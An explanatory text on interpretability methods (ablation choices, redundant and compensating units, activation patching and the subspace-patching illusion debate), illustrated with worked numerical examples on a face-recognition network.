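To remove a unit, experimenters replace its activity with another value, because the next layer still takes that activity as input. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, mean ablation with the unit's average activity over many pictures, and resampling ablation with the unit's activity on another picture chosen at random.

Suppose a unit's activity is close to 5 for every picture, and the network adds 0.4 times that activity to a score. The unit carries almost no information because its activity hardly changes between pictures. Yet setting the activity to 0, called zero ablation, lowers every score by about 2, which could change many decisions if the threshold stays the same. Setting it to its mean changes almost nothing. Zero ablation has a large effect here because it removes a constant that the rest of the network had adjusted to during training.

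The mean is not always the gentler choice. Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation. They therefore used zero in their other experiments. One possible reason is that many units are silent for most pictures. Suppose that a unit has an activity of 0 on nine pictures in ten and 10 on the rest, and again adds 0.4 times its value to the score. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. The three methods then have these effects:

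| Ablation | Unit always near 5 | Unit at 0 on 90 per cent of pictures and at 10 on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Every score falls by about 2 | 10 per cent of scores fall by 4 |
| Mean | Almost no change | 90 per cent rise by 0.4, 10 per cent fall by 3.6 |
| Resampling | Almost no change | On average, 9 per cent rise by 4 and 9 per cent fall by 4 |

Mean ablation changes every score in the last column, whereas zero ablation changes only 10 per cent of them. Resampling uses only values that the unit actually takes, but it can combine them with activity that never occurs with them, such as a strong signal for a beard in a picture of a child. It adds signals as well as removing them, so the experimenter has to average over many random draws.

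The same choice arises for internal directions. Erasing a gender direction from an embedding z, for example, is a zero ablation. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the average of w·z over many faces, the corresponding mean ablation is

z′ = z − (w·z − m)w

which removes the differences between faces along w but leaves their common value in place.

### Backups and compensation

Units can be redundant, as long hair and earrings were for the gender classifier that accepted either. Suppose an output is the larger of two signals, and both equal 3 whenever a face is present. Removing either signal leaves the output at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0.

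A backup can also be inactive until it is needed. Suppose the output is A + B, where A is 3 when a face is present and B is computed as 3 − A. When a face is present, B is normally 0. Removing A raises B to 3, so the output does not change. Removing B does not change the output because B was already 0. To reveal what A contributes, the experimenter has to remove A while holding B at 0, which reduces the output to 0. Recording B after removing A would also reveal the compensation.

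*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this kind of compensation in language models, which varies in extent from one input to another. It also describes an experiment on mice that were planning a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one half of the brain, the region's activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover in time. Either half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half would not have established.

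A feature may also be spread over so many units that removing one makes no visible difference. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which one unit distinguished grammatical words such as "the" from words with more content. Removing that unit's contribution hardly changed the model's predictions. The paper recommends removing the feature's direction instead, which removes the feature's contribution from all the units at once. However, the direction may also carry other features. In face embeddings, for example, a direction for gender may also carry hair length.

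### Copying activity between photographs

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two photographs chosen to differ in one particular way, saves the internal activity from one run, and replaces part of the activity in the other run with the saved activity from the same place. The later layers then compute their output from the mixture.

Suppose that a face-recognition network compares a man's photograph with his passport picture, in which he wears no glasses. The match score is 0.70 for the original photograph and 0.50 for a copy to which an editor has added glasses. The experimenter suspects that a group of units, G, is involved. Copying G's activity from the original into the run with glasses raises the score to 0.66. The share of the lost score that this restores is

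(0.66 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.50) = 80 per cent

Copying in the other direction, from the run with glasses into the original, lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.62, only 40 per cent of the full drop. The figures differ because changing G and the rest of the layer together has a larger effect than the two separate changes added up. Changing only G to its state with glasses lowers the score by 0.08, changing only the rest lowers it by 0.04, and changing both lowers it by 0.20. It would therefore be misleading to report that 80 per cent of the effect passes through G without giving the direction of copying.

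Hu and colleagues warn that the result can also depend on how the experimenter alters the input and what they measure. If the network reports a match for any score above 0.40, all four scores in the example count as matches, and someone who recorded only the decisions would see no effect. With a threshold of 0.65, patching would reverse the decision in both directions.

Patching can test a proposed mechanism when the experimenter states in advance what G does. Suppose the hypothesis is that G detects the frames of the glasses, and a later group of units, H, responds by giving less weight to the eyes. Copying G's state from the run with glasses into the original run should then change H to the state it has with glasses. If the experimenter repeats this while holding H at its original value, the score should stay at 0.70. A fall would mean that G also affects the score by another route.

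The proposal also predicts that G's activity from a picture of another person in similar glasses should lower the score in the same way, while its activity from a picture of someone in a hat should not. If a fringe of hair over the eyes has the same effect as glasses, G probably responds to anything that covers the eyes. The first patch shows that changing G changes the score, but the other tests are needed to find out what G computes. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

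### A change through an inactive path

Researchers patch internal directions as well as units. To copy the value along a direction v from run A into run B, they replace B's activity z_B with

z′ = z_B + (v·z_A − v·z_B)v

where v has length 1. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that this can change the output through a path that is normally inactive.

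Two units are enough to see the problem. The activity of the first is 1 when a person wears glasses and 0 otherwise, but nothing in the later layers depends on it. The second is 0 for every ordinary photograph, although the score would change if it ever became active. A photograph with glasses therefore gives (1, 0) and one without gives (0, 0). Now take v = (0.6, 0.8). The values along v are 0.6 and 0, so patching from the photograph with glasses adds

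0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)

to the activity for the photograph without them. The second unit rises from 0 to 0.48 and the score changes. It looks as if v carries information about glasses to the score. But copying the complete activity of both units would give (1, 0) and leave the score as it was. The direction combines a unit that varies with glasses but has no effect with a unit that has an effect but never varies.

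This matters in practice because some methods search for the direction whose patching has the largest effect, and they can select a mixture like v. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in GPT-2 Small, a language model. As a check, they split a direction into a part that can affect the later layers and a part that can't, then patched only the part that can. In the two-unit example, that part is the second unit, whose activity is 0 in both photographs, so patching it does nothing and the apparent effect disappears.

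Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

Another pair of units illustrates the objection to the definition. Suppose one unit is 1 for glasses, the other is 1 for a hat, and the later layers respond only to their sum. A photograph with glasses and no hat gives (1, 0), and one with a hat and no glasses gives (0, 1). Copying both units from one run to the other leaves the sum at 1. Copying only the glasses unit from the first photograph into the run on the second gives (1, 1), which raises the sum to 2. The check would find no effect, because the later layers respond only to the sum and the sum is the same in both photographs. It would therefore count the glasses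 unit as an illusion, even though that unit does carry information about glasses to the output.

More photographs can separate the two cases. When only the glasses differ, as between (1, 0) and (0, 0), patching changes the sum by 1 even when the experimenter copies both units. No pair of ordinary photographs would produce this change in the first example, because the effective unit is always 0. The state (1, 1) also occurs whenever someone wears both glasses and a hat, whereas (0.36, 0.48) never occurs. A failed check therefore does not refute the explanation by itself, but it is a reason to try other pairs and to ask whether the patched activity is realistic.

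### Evidence that researchers now ask for

Researchers have no agreed standard for evaluating claims about mechanisms. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework for evaluating these claims and note recent calls for them to be reproducible and falsifiable. Several other papers from 2026 suggest or use more specific tests.

Other units might have served as well as the chosen ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends repeating the selection on at least five resampled versions of the training data. For each pair of selections, the experimenter divides the number of units that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. If two selections of 100 units share 80, the result is 80/120 = 0.67, and the paper treats an average below 0.7 as a warning. Another warning is that more than about 30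 per cent of the selected units correlate above 0.7 with some unit that was left out. The two equal signals in the redundancy example would fail this second test, because the procedure could select either one and leave out the other.

Removing any other direction of the same size might do equal harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed a direction that separates visual from textual activity in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. Accuracy on a written navigation task fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. In a comparison with other directions that accounted for as much of the model's activity, removing the visual direction harmed the spatial task by 15.2 points more than the logical one. The average difference for the other directions was −1.9 points,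 so the amount of activity removed did not explain the result.

Some models process images along one path to understand them and along another to generate them. In such models, Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe could read spatial information on the understanding path, but removing that information did not selectively harm spatial tasks. The direction with a selective effect was on the generation path.

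Hu and colleagues also ask for an account of how the parts depend on one another and a test of whether that account holds in other networks. They cite evidence that networks can follow much the same procedure with different components. A claim about "unit 115" may therefore be false of a retrained network even if a claim about the procedure is still true.

### From a facial feature to a match score

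None of these experiments traces a full path from a facial feature to a match score. Dobs and colleagues found units that matter for recognising faces, but did not identify which facial features those units respond to or how the units affect the similarity of two embeddings. Studies that erase gender from embeddings change only the network's final output, and do not trace how the network computes the gender information in it.

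The effect of patching is harder to trace in a match score than in a label, because the score also depends on a second photograph. If patching moves one embedding by Δ and the other embedding is z, the score changes by Δ·z, ignoring any rescaling. Suppose that adding glasses moves the embedding by 0.1 along some direction, and that people with glasses have a value of 0.2 along it while people without have −0.2. The score then rises by 0.02 against a person with glasses and falls by 0.02 against a person without, so the average change over equal numbers of both is zero. An experimenter would therefore have to predict the change for each kind of pair and check the predictions on people whose photographs were not used to find the direction.
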